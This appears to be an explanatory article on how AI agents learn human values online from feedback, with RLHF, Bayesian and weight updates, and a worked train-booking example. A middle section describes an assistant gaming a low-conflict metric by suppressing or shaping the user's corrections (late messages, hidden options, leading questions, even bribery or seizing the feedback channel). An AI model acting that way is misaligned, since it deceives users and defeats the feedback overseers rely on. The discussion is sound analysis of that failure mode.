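# Learning human values from feedback over time

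## What it means to learn values while acting

In value learning, an artificial agent estimates what people want, using evidence they provide, and decides what to do based on that estimate. In the older approach, programmers specify the agent's entire goal before it starts work. Value learning can also take place before the agent starts work, in which case the agent fits its estimate to examples people supply and then keeps it fixed. An agent that learns while acting continues to update its estimate as it works. For example, it might place an order or book a ticket today, receive a complaint tomorrow, and adjust its estimate.

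Such an agent chooses actions quickly, perhaps hundreds in a day, while a slower process revises its value model, the agent's stored estimate of what people value. A single complaint should usually change this model only a little. The model can be a few weights, a set of probabilities, a neural network or a page of written notes. A bare log of past events works poorly as a value model. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, describes a user who has repeatedly turned down one brand of wine and then asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Assistants that could only look up fragments of the past, such as old purchases and a bad review, ordered the wrong wine or none at all.

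Either process can fail while the other works. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on whether an assistant learns how a user likes to be helped, and found that even a memory holding the right preference had trouble overriding the underlying model's default manner. The test covered only four users, but in general an agent can have a correct value model and still fail to act on it.

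### Terms

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it over complete histories of what the agent did and observed, so two journeys that end at the same station can score differently. The true reward, if there is one, is the reward function that would express what the person values. The agent never observes it directly. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, given what has happened so far.

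Feedback is anything a person does that gives evidence about her values. Ratings and answers are obvious examples. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also count pushing a robot aside, switching it off, and even leaving shoes lined up by the front door, since someone took the trouble to line them up. They treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so she evidently preferred stopping it to letting it continue, and the robot should use that evidence in its later behavior too.

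Conflict is a disagreement between what the value model ranks best and what a person's feedback indicates. Online learning happens while the agent acts, so its actions can affect what it learns. This influence causes most of the difficulty.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a system that learns human preferences while it acts. A policy plays a video game or moves a simulated robot, and is trained to score well on an estimated reward function. A person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The system then refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons gathered so far. These three steps run in parallel, so the reward estimate keeps changing while the policy trains, and the team chose training methods that tolerate this.

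### Why designers want it

A reward function written once is usually wrong somewhere, and people notice the error only once the agent acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for the action of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Armstrong, Leike and their co-authors describe the usual cycle, in which a designer writes a simple proxy for what the user wants, the user sees the agent exploit it, and the designer adds a requirement. A person who stays involved during training can catch each exploit as the agent discovers it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and stopped their agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

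People may also be unable to write their values down, even with unlimited patience. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, cites an experiment in which men chose the photograph they preferred from a pair of women's faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph, and many of the men then explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compares specifying values to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language beat programs built on linguists' rules, and he expects learned values to beat written ones in the same way. The comparison is a fair argument against rules, but people who invent reasons for choices they never made are also unreliable sources of feedback.

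Values also change over time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests of users through a million records of real online activity. In 77 per cent of the traces the user kept returning to the same interest, in 8 per cent a new one grew, and in 13 per cent an old one faded. These figures measure engagement, which depends partly on what a platform shows people, so they are at best a rough guide to how values change. They do suggest that an assistant with a fixed profile of a user would stay right about most of the user's interests but become less accurate about the rest.

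*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns one user's preferences as it acts. It keeps written notes on those preferences, asks a question when the notes hold nothing relevant, and revises them when the user objects to what it did. In the paper's example, a user called Kate first says that she likes Coke, and later explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. When the agent later serves tea, following its notes, it learns that she has switched to coffee. Asking when unsure could not have prevented this mistake, because the agent had no doubt about what she wanted. The paper calls this state "confidently wrong".

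They also prove that if a user's preferences switch at most *K* times over *T* tasks, and the instructions are otherwise clear, an agent that never uses corrections after the fact makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *T*. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes at most about *K* mistakes. With five switches in a thousand tasks, the second agent makes at most about five mistakes, while the first makes some constant fraction of a thousand. The proof assumes that feedback after a mistake reveals the right action, which in practice requires the user to notice the mistake, bother to object and say what she wanted.

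### The train assistant

A small example will serve for the rest of the subject. An assistant books train journeys for one woman who travels most weeks. She cares about cheapness and about comfort, and the assistant has to learn how she weighs one against the other. Its value model is a single number *w*, the weight on cheapness, between 0 and 1. Each train has a cheapness score and a comfort score out of ten, and the assistant ranks trains by

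score = *w* × cheapness + (1 − *w*) × comfort.

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two trains for a traveler. The slow train scores 9 for cheapness and 3 for comfort, and the direct train scores 4 and 8. The assistant starts with a weight of *w* = 0.7 on cheapness and 0.3 on comfort, which gives the slow train 7.2 and the direct train 5.2, so it books the slow train. The traveler's own weight on cheapness is 0.4, which gives the slow train 5.4 and the direct train 6.4, so she cancels the booking and takes the direct train.

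That conflict is informative. The two trains tie at *w* = 0.5, so if she chose carefully, her weight is below that. But the assistant can't tell from one cancellation that her weight is 0.4, and she may just have had a heavy suitcase that day, much as Kate wanted tea only when sleepy. The assistant should move *w* part of the way down and wait for more evidence, using an update rule that allows for people's occasional mistakes.

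### Three ways for conflict to fall

Suppose that the company running the assistant wants to know whether it is learning, and counts how often she corrects it. Over the first 40 journeys she corrects 16 bookings. Over a later 40 she corrects 4. The improvement looks large, but the count mixes together two quantities. Write *E* for the share of bookings that are wrong by her own weight, and *R* for the share of wrong bookings that she corrects. Leaving aside corrections that she makes by mistake, the recorded rate of conflict is

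*C* = *E* × *R*.

If 20 of the first 40 bookings were wrong, then *E* was 0.5, *R* was 0.8 and *C* was 0.4. The company and the assistant see only *C*. *C* can fall to 0.1 in any of the ways below (the numbers are invented).

| | *w* in the value model | Her own weight | Wrong bookings in 40 | Corrections in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 0.40 | 20 | 16 |
| The value model becomes more accurate | 0.45 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 |
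| The assistant avoids or shapes her feedback | 0.70 | 0.40 | 20 | 4 |
| She changes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5 | 4 |

The value model becomes more accurate when the assistant learns from her cancellations and moves *w* close to the weight she uses. The assistant then books the direct train on mornings like the one above.

When the assistant avoids or shapes her feedback, it keeps booking the slow train and she objects less. It might send the itinerary late at night, after free cancellation has ended, or list only the three cheapest trains so that she never sees the faster ones. It might ask whether she would like to save money again, a question to which most people say yes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists more such methods for an agent that learns by asking questions: choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using ambiguous or leading wording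 and, at the extreme, bribing or threatening the respondent or taking over the channel and supplying the answers itself. The assistant can adopt the milder methods without scheming. If late messages happen to draw fewer corrections, and training favours whatever draws fewer corrections, the assistant will drift towards sending messages late.

Finally, she may come to agree with the value model. After a year of slow trains she may have forgotten what the direct one was like, or got used to standing. Or her rent may have gone up, in which case the assistant did not cause the change and was just lucky. Hibbard takes seriously the possibility that an assistant could cause such a change, because of his own earlier work. In 2001 he proposed that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as reinforcement. He later accepted that such a system might alter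 people so that they expressed more happiness, whether or not it had benefited them.

The assistant has learned what she values only in the first of the three cases, but a training rule that rewards low conflict gives all three the same reward. Armstrong, Leike and their co-authors trace the problem to online learning itself, because the human's feedback becomes a target for optimisation once the agent pursues a reward and learns it at the same time. The rule can even penalise good conduct. If the assistant makes cancelling easier, so that she corrects every wrong booking, *R* rises from 0.8 to 1 and *C* from 0.4 to 0.5, though the bookings are no worse than before.

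Researchers can often tell the cases apart because they know the right answers. In many of Christiano's experiments, the task had an ordinary score that the experimenters could see but the agent could not. Liang and colleagues define a mistake as any action other than the best one under the user's actual preferences, whether or not anybody complains. That corresponds to *E*, which is the right thing to measure, but nobody has it for a real passenger.

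### A short history

The natural remedy is to stop rewarding agreement and treat feedback as evidence about something outside the agent. *Value Learning*, an overview on the AI safety research forum LessWrong, traces the idea to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise its rewards would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed instead an agent that starts out uncertain about its goal, considers many possible utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes, much like reward functions) and weights each by its probability given what has happened so far.

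In his book, first released in 2014, Hibbard added that the agent must keep relearning human values, because they will evolve and people would regard it as a catastrophe to live under machines serving their old ones. To keep the agent from changing people to suit itself, he also had it judge future outcomes by the values people hold now.

Armstrong pointed out in 2015 that an agent learning new values already has some, and that its existing values give it a motive to influence what it learns next. For example, an agent that can predict the answer to a question may prefer not to ask it.

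In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as what is now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the reward and the human a reason to teach it. The researchers note that the robot should not copy the human's desires. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee, not want coffee itself. Their definition keeps the human's reward function fixed throughout the game, so it does not cover someone whose tastes change.

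In 2017, Christiano's team made learning from human judgements practical on a much larger scale. Their approach is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a reward model on human judgements and then training a policy to score well on it. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robotics tasks with feedback on less than 1 per cent of their interactions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time and no hand-written reward function.

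Many recent assistants keep their estimate of a particular user in written notes, which makes the slow process of learning easy to observe. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user's tastes in food over 20 tasks. An assistant that maintained a running summary removed spicy food and pork from her preferences when she stopped liking them, added Cantonese cooking, and kept her standing requirement that delivery take no more than 30 minutes. Its reward was 0.18 higher than that of an assistant that searched stored records for relevant entries, mainly because the searching assistant failed to retrieve the right entries even though it had stored them.

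## Storing an estimate of human values and updating it from feedback

An agent can store its estimate of a user's values as written notes, probabilities for several candidate reward functions, a short list of weights, or a neural network that scores outcomes. Written notes are easy to read, but there is no formula for how much to revise them after one complaint. The other three have exact update rules, which start from an assumption about how people choose.

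### Probabilities over reward functions

Suppose the train assistant considers only two possibilities, that its passenger cares most about price or that she cares most about comfort, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. If she cares most about price, a cheap train is worth 2 to her and a comfortable one 1. If she cares most about comfort, the values are reversed. One morning she books the cheap train herself, and the assistant has to decide how much to conclude from that.

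If people always took the option they valued most, a single booking would settle the matter. But people misread timetables and press the wrong button. Researchers therefore usually assume noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(choice) = exp(*β* × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(*β* × reward) over all the options.

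The parameter *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she picks at random, and when *β* is large she almost always picks the best option. Her choice probabilities depend only on *β* times the difference in reward between options, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling *β*.

At *β* = 1, a passenger who cares most about price books the cheap train with probability e² ÷ (e² + e), or 0.73. A passenger who cares most about comfort books it with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to one. Here the products are 0.5 × 0.73 for "price" and 0.5 × 0.27 for "comfort", so the probability of "price" rises from 0.5 to 0.73. At *β* = 3, the same booking raises it to 0.95. Each further cheap booking multiplies the odds on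 "price" by e to the power *β*, which is about 2.7 at *β* = 1 and about 20 at *β* = 3.

An assistant that overrates her reliability therefore becomes overconfident. Suppose half of a large group of passengers care most about price and half about comfort, and their real *β* is 1. Among those who book the cheap train once, 27 in 100 care most about comfort, but an assistant that assumes *β* = 3 expects only 5 in 100 to.

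Jeon and colleagues justify the noisily rational formula by supposing we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The formula then gives the distribution that adds the least further information (the maximum-entropy distribution). A wider margin corresponds to a lower *β*.

The formula treats mistakes as random slips, which tend to cancel out over many choices, but habits and biases don't. If the booking page lists the cheapest train first and she clicks on it without looking, then after ten mornings the formula gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of "price" at *β* = 1, whatever she cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work showing that people's systematic departures from rationality distort the inference.

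With a probability for each reward function on the designer's list, the agent can represent any of them and track how unsure it is. It can't learn a reward function missing from the list, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero however much evidence arrives. A person can easily check two hypotheses, but a realistic list may have thousands, and Jeon and colleagues note that the exact calculation is often intractable. Many systems therefore approximate it or keep only the reward function that fits best.

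### Feature weights

Keeping one best guess leads to the form of value model that the train assistant already had, which is a weight on each feature of a journey. Write *θ* for the weights on cheapness and comfort. When she replaces the assistant's plan with her own, the assistant updates by

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × (features of her plan − features of the agent's plan),

where *α* is a small number that sets the step size. How *α* should change over time is a separate problem.

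With *θ* = (0.7, 0.3) and features scored from 0 to 1, the assistant books a train that scores 0.8 for cheapness and 0.3 for comfort. She switches to one that scores 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting the scores of the assistant's train from hers gives (−0.3, +0.6), so with *α* = 0.1 the new weights are (0.67, 0.36). Under the old weights, the assistant's train scored 0.65 and hers 0.62. Under the new ones, its train scores 0.644 and hers 0.659, so the assistant would now choose as she did. The weights no longer add up to one, but rankings depend only on their ratio. Rescaling them to add up to one gives *w* = 0.65, down from 0.70.

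A correction doesn't always reverse the ranking. The slow and direct trains from the earlier example differ by (−0.5, +0.5) on this scale. If the estimate starts again at (0.7, 0.3), the two trains tie after she cancels the slow one four times, and the assistant prefers the direct one after she cancels a fifth time.

The rule follows from noisily rational choice. Suppose she chose between just the two plans, and let *p* be the probability of her choice under the current weights. To raise *p* fastest, *θ* should move in the direction *β* × (1 − *p*) × (features of her plan − features of the assistant's plan). The simple rule moves *θ* in this direction but replaces *β* × (1 − *p*) with the constant *α*. This makes the rule easier to run, but a correction that was fairly likely under the current weights now moves them as far as one that was unlikely.

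The best-known use of such updates is in robotics. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) noted that robots usually treated a person's push as a disturbance and went back to their original behaviour once it ended. They proposed treating the push as an observation about hidden parameters of the task's objective. *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), a journal article on the same idea, adds that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrongly. Gradient updates from corrections are slightly older. Jeon and colleagues credit an online method of this kind to 2015 work by Ashesh Jain and others, in which a person supplied an improved version of the robot's path and the robot took one step towards weights that would explain it.

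A push is harder to learn from than a cancelled booking because the update needs the features of a whole plan, and the person has moved the robot at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues describe an approach in which the robot keeps the start and end of its path fixed and bends the rest smoothly to pass through the point to which the person pushed it. The robot then treats the bent path as the person's plan. If she pushes a cup lower over a table, the robot infers that she would also have liked it lower for some distance on either side of the point where she pushed.

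Weights are the easiest value model to inspect, as long as the features have sensible names. Anyone can see that the assistant puts 0.67 on cheapness and 0.36 on comfort, and can object. But a single set of weights doesn't show whether it is based on two corrections or two hundred. A plain weighted sum also can't represent a passenger who wants comfort only on journeys over three hours, unless someone adds a feature for that.

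### Reward models trained on comparisons

A reward model removes the need for named features. A neural network takes a description of an outcome, such as a video clip or a piece of text, and produces a score *r*. People compare outcomes in pairs, and training adjusts the network so that its scores predict their choices. The standard measure of error is the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who studied paired comparisons in 1952. For each pair it is

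loss = −log *σ*(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*)).

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a noisily rational person with *β* = 1 would make her choice between the two options. Minimising the total loss therefore finds the scores that make the full set of recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the network scores the slow train at 1.2 and the direct train at 0.2, and she says she prefers the direct one. The network had given that answer a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. If she had preferred the slow train, the loss would have been 0.31. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the answer she gives, so it is nearly three times as large for the surprising answer as for the expected one.

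A large enough network can learn patterns that no designer thought to name, such as a passenger wanting comfort only on long journeys, but it is much harder to inspect. None of its parameters stands for comfort, so a reviewer has to give it examples and look at the scores. A single score means little, because adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Errors that a reviewer misses matter more once a policy optimises hard for the model's scores, because it then produces outputs that the model scores wrongly.

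### Feedback as a choice among options

Passengers give other kinds of feedback besides comparing pairs of trains. Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as a choice among options, which they call "reward-rational choice", so these other kinds can serve as evidence too. The designer specifies the options and a grounding, which maps each option to a course of events that a reward function can score. The noisily rational formula then applies as before. The table shows this method applied to the train assistant.

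| What she does | Her options | What the assistant compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two itineraries | The two itineraries | One itinerary with the other |
| Moves a booking to a later train | Every change she could have made | The journey after her change with the journeys after other changes |
| Cancels and books nothing | Cancel, or leave the booking alone | No journey with the booked journey |
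| Gives a thumbs down | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The booked journey with the one she expected |

A stop order on its own gives little information about what a person values. Jeon and colleagues treat stopping a robot as choosing the path so far, followed by standing still, over the path the robot would have completed. When the passenger cancels and books nothing, the assistant learns that this journey was worse for her than no journey, but not which train she would have liked. If she moves the booking to a later train, the assistant learns more, because she chose that change over many others.

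Taking a thumbs down literally can mislead an assistant. Jeon and colleagues cite studies which found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. A passenger who has come to expect poor bookings may give a thumbs up to a mediocre one. An assistant that treated her ratings as scores would rank that booking above a good one that slightly disappointed her.

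Instructions work in a similar way. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But if the speaker had wanted that, she would have told it to stay still, so a robot that considers what else she could have said will infer that she wants it to go around the water.

The options a person chooses from also limit what her feedback can reveal. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room to reach a goal, and the reward has weights for avoiding a rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A person who compares two paths that both end at the goal can show that she wants the rug left alone, but not that she cares about the goal. If she demonstrates a whole path, she could have ended it anywhere, so ending at the goal is evidence that she wants the robot to get there. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the robot had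 little information about the reward. Comparisons became more informative later, for fine adjustments.

The agent can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate *β* for each kind. Suppose she books the cheap train in a hurry (*β* = 1) and that evening compares two itineraries with care and picks the comfortable one (*β* = 3). The booking multiplies the odds on "price" by e, and the comparison divides them by e³. Starting from even odds, the final probability of "price" is 0.12. This calculation assumes that the two choices are independent given her values. If she cancelled a train because of a heavy suitcase and then complained about the train for the same reason, the calculation would count the same fact twice.

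*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that methods that combine several kinds of feedback need either prior information about the tasks the person has in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour. It says Jeon and colleagues' method needs the prior information. Both requirements are inconvenient for a robot that must respond while someone is holding its arm.

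The assistant often has to guess which options the person had, and a wrong guess can make it treat an uninformative choice as evidence. Suppose the direct train had sold out on the morning she booked the slow one. She had no choice, so both hypotheses give her booking a probability of one, and the assistant should stay at 0.5. If it believes that the direct train was available, it moves to 0.73 or 0.95, depending on *β*. An assistant that lists only the three cheapest trains and does not record that it did so will make this error repeatedly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

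### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Collecting more data does not remove the need to guess *β*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an agent cannot learn both *β* and a person's values from her behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. The agent sees only her behaviour, and any reward function could produce any behaviour given the right planner.

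The proof takes one line because it can use a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The train example provides a less artificial case. A passenger who cares most about price, with *β* = 1, books the cheap train 73 per cent of the time. So does a passenger who cares most about comfort but tends to choose what is worse for her, with *β* = −1, so no number of bookings can distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann make the strongest version of this point by assuming that the agent knows the person's behaviour perfectly from the start and has nothing left to observe.

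An agent can't rule out the second passenger just by preferring simple explanations, even though she seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the perverse passenger is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also found explanations that are close to the simplest possible but useless. One is that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.

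The sensible explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to spell out her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and label it a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong that effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proof that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reward function from its reverse does not depend on this conjecture, though it assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short to write.

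Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Asking people directly about their values helps less than one might expect, because their answers are also behaviour, and shift with the order of the questions. In one study of a famous puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the researchers argued for one.

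Yet people judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as that someone who fails an exam did not want to fail. They call these normative assumptions and think a small set of them might be enough. The result therefore leaves room for value learning, but it shows that some of what the agent believes about her values comes from its designers, who chose *β*, the option set and the list of biases to allow for. Those choices need to be examined as carefully as the data.

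### People who are still learning what they like

Even the right *β* may change over time. Someone who has just moved to a new city takes crowded trains for a few weeks because she doesn't yet know which ones to avoid. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only such a person's actions and tries to infer her reward function. Her values stay fixed while she learns how to satisfy them.

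The analysis first assumes only that, as the person learns, her average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. In the simplest setting, the total shortfall from acting on that prediction exceeds her own by at most a fixed amount. But no method can be sure of recovering how much she values each option, because for any method there is some learner of this kind for whom the error in the estimated rewards doesn't shrink.

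The gap matters as soon as circumstances change. After a few months she always takes the direct train, so the assistant can safely book it. Then the fare goes up by a third. Her record shows that she preferred the direct train to the slow one at the old prices, but not by how much, so the assistant can't tell whether she still does.

The observer can learn more if she keeps making noisily rational mistakes while her own estimates of the options converge on the truth. The observer can then count how often she takes each option and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time. If she takes the direct train 73 per cent of the time, the gap in reward between the two trains is 1 ÷ *β*. If she takes it 95 per cent of the time, the gap is about 3 ÷ *β*. Her occasional slow trains reveal the size of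 the gap, which the observer couldn't learn if she always took the direct one. But the observer has to know *β* to calculate it, which brings back the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Whether an observer of this noisier learner can also be sure of matching her choice probabilities remains an open conjecture.

### Raters who have beliefs about the agent

A person's feedback may also depend on their beliefs about the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A rater who trusts the car's driving prefers the cliff road, while one who doubts it prefers the inland road. Both want to arrive quickly and safely, but a reward model fitted to their answers would record a difference in values.

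To check whether beliefs affect ratings in practice, researchers showed people pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both drove legally. Before rating 15 pairs, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. They recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each group.

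People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious videos more than people who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched nothing. The analysis included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The study is therefore moderate evidence that beliefs about an agent can shift ratings, but weak evidence about the size of that shift when people haven't seen a dramatic video.

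What raters ought to believe is less obvious. Dandekar and colleagues argue that they should judge each action by how well the agent will carry on after training, since a risky start is only good if the agent can finish the job. They simulated this in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, where the agent moved at random a fixed share of the time and artificial raters assumed a share that could differ from the true one. Accurate beliefs usually helped. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for raters who assumed no random moves. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, raters who assumed no random moves did better than accurate ones, at 3.1 against 1.5.

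The train passenger may do the same. If the assistant once left her stranded after a missed connection, she may reject every journey with a change. The assistant then lowers its estimate of how much she cares about price, even though she is rejecting these journeys because she doubts it can rebook her. If it later gets better at rebooking, it will still rely on its value model and steer her away from cheap trains with a change.

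### Values that the features leave out

In all of these cases the agent at least has the right features to weigh. Suppose instead that she dislikes arriving after midnight, but the assistant's only features are cheapness and comfort. It books a late train that scores 0.8 for cheapness and 0.6 for comfort, and she switches to an earlier one that scores 0.6 on both. The difference is (−0.2, 0), so with *α* = 0.1 the weight on cheapness falls from 0.70 to 0.68. After ten such corrections it is 0.50, and the assistant starts paying for extra comfort on daytime journeys, which she never asked for. If the early and late trains cost the same, the difference is (0, 0) and the assistant learns nothing, however many times she corrects it.

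Updating probabilities over reward functions also fails to capture a preference that depends on an unlisted feature. When the fares are equal, the two trains look identical on the listed features, so every hypothesis predicts that she will pick each train half the time. Her choice therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the hypotheses under Bayes' rule. If she picks the early train every time, this suggests to the designer that a feature is missing, but the update rule can't add one.

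A neural network can build its own features, but these may group situations differently than people do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) cite work by Andreea Bobu and others for the claim that modern models often fail to represent the world as people do, and test whether this difference matters for learning values.

The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or resting after a month of exercise. Two hundred people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people per value. Another 200 rated how similar the actions were to one another. The team also collected similarity ratings from 20 language models and gave each set of similarity ratings to a simple learning agent as its fixed measure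 of how alike the actions were. The agent made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn from a set of 25, and received a noisy version of the human score after each choice. The team then tested it on the other 25 actions without further learning.

Agents whose similarity ratings were closer to people's generally earned higher scores. For morality, the rank correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the unseen actions. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more human-like agent always did better.) The correlation on the unseen actions was highest, at 0.77, when human-likeness was measured only by how the agent related new actions to familiar ones. This fits the purpose of a representation, which is to let a penalty for one theft count against other thefts.

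An agent that measures similarity by the wrong features can learn values poorly. In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave one agent human similarity ratings and another a similarity measure based only on the length of each description. While learning morality, the agent with human ratings chose actions that people had scored below 50 about 38 times in 1,000, compared with 594 times for the agent that used length. The agent that used length learned better when length was the goal, so human ratings are not better for every task. In other simulations, an agent with a badly distorted similarity measure did worse than one that learned about each action separately.

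The results for safety during learning are less consistent. For four of the ten values, including morality and compassion, agents with more human-like representations took slightly more bad actions while they learned. Wynn and colleagues found that many of these actions fell just under the cutoff of 50, and that the same agents took far fewer severely bad actions. More human-like representations also did not reliably help with unseen actions when the agents were learning how difficult people found each action, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

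That exception matters for an assistant that serves one passenger. The agents learned scores averaged over 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the experiment did not test whether a representation that suits the average person also suits an unusual person. The team also asked nine chat models to choose actions directly from a written list of past rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, so it was hard to measure whether a more human-like representation made any difference.

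## Choosing how fast the estimate changes and when to ask

Every update rule determines how far one piece of feedback moves the value model. For the train assistant's weights, the step size *α* controls this, and the earlier example simply set it to 0.1. A small step averages out misclicks and bad days, so one odd cancellation does little harm, but the assistant may keep acting on old values for months after the passenger has changed. A large step lets the assistant adapt quickly to real changes, but it also makes each misclick or bad day shift the weights more.

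### What each speed costs

The trade-off is easiest to see in a running average. Suppose each journey gives the assistant a noisy reading *x* of the passenger's weight on cheapness. (This is generous, since a real cancellation only shows which side of a tie her weight is on.) The assistant updates by

*w* ← *w* + *α* × (*x* − *w*).

On average, each reading closes a fraction *α* of the gap between the estimate and her weight, so after *n* readings a fraction (1 − *α*)ⁿ remains. After a sudden change in her preference, closing 90 per cent of the gap takes 22 readings with *α* = 0.1 and 4 with *α* = 0.5.

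The larger step pays for its speed in lasting noise. Write σ² for the variance of one reading and *V* for the variance of the estimate once it has settled. Each update keeps (1 − *α*)²*V* from the old estimate and adds *α*²σ² from the new reading. Setting the total equal to *V* gives

*V* = σ² × *α* ÷ (2 − *α*).

That is about 5 per cent of the variance of one reading at *α* = 0.1, and 33 per cent at *α* = 0.5. It never reaches zero while *α* stays constant, no matter how long the assistant works for her.

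To see how this affects bookings, suppose her weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Every journey offers the same slow train and direct train as before, which are equally good for her at a weight of 0.5. Each reading has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Step size *α* | Readings to close 90% of the gap | Lasting variance, as a share of one reading's | Wrong bookings right after the change | Wrong bookings per 100 once settled |
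|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 5% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 11% | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 2 | 19 |

If her preference changes once every 50 journeys, or about once a year, the smallest and largest steps both produce 11 or 12 wrong bookings over those 50 journeys, and *α* = 0.2 produces about 8. If it changes once every 200 journeys, the smallest step is best, with about 14 wrong bookings against 40 for the largest. The best step size therefore depends on how often her preference changes and how noisy her feedback is, and the assistant knows neither at the start.

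Designers who assume that values are fixed often shrink the step over time. With *α* = 1/*n* for the *n*th reading, the estimate is the plain average of all the readings, and its noise shrinks towards zero. But if her weight changes after 50 readings, the assistant would need another 450 to move its estimate 90 per cent of the way to the new weight.

Bayes' rule over a fixed list of reward functions is just as slow, because it counts her first booking as heavily as her latest. After 50 cheap bookings, she would have to make 50 comfortable ones to bring the odds back to even. The assistant can avoid this by assuming a small chance, say 2 per cent, before each journey that she has switched between caring most about price and caring most about comfort. At *β* = 1, the probability of "price" then levels off at about 0.99 during the cheap bookings, and four comfortable bookings in a row bring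 it below a half.

These calculations count pieces of feedback, which may arrive slowly. *COPE* (2026) studies one assistant that serves many users, can't see their preferences, and gets comments on only some of its answers. If the train passenger comments on one journey in five, 22 readings take 110 journeys, or more than two years of travel.

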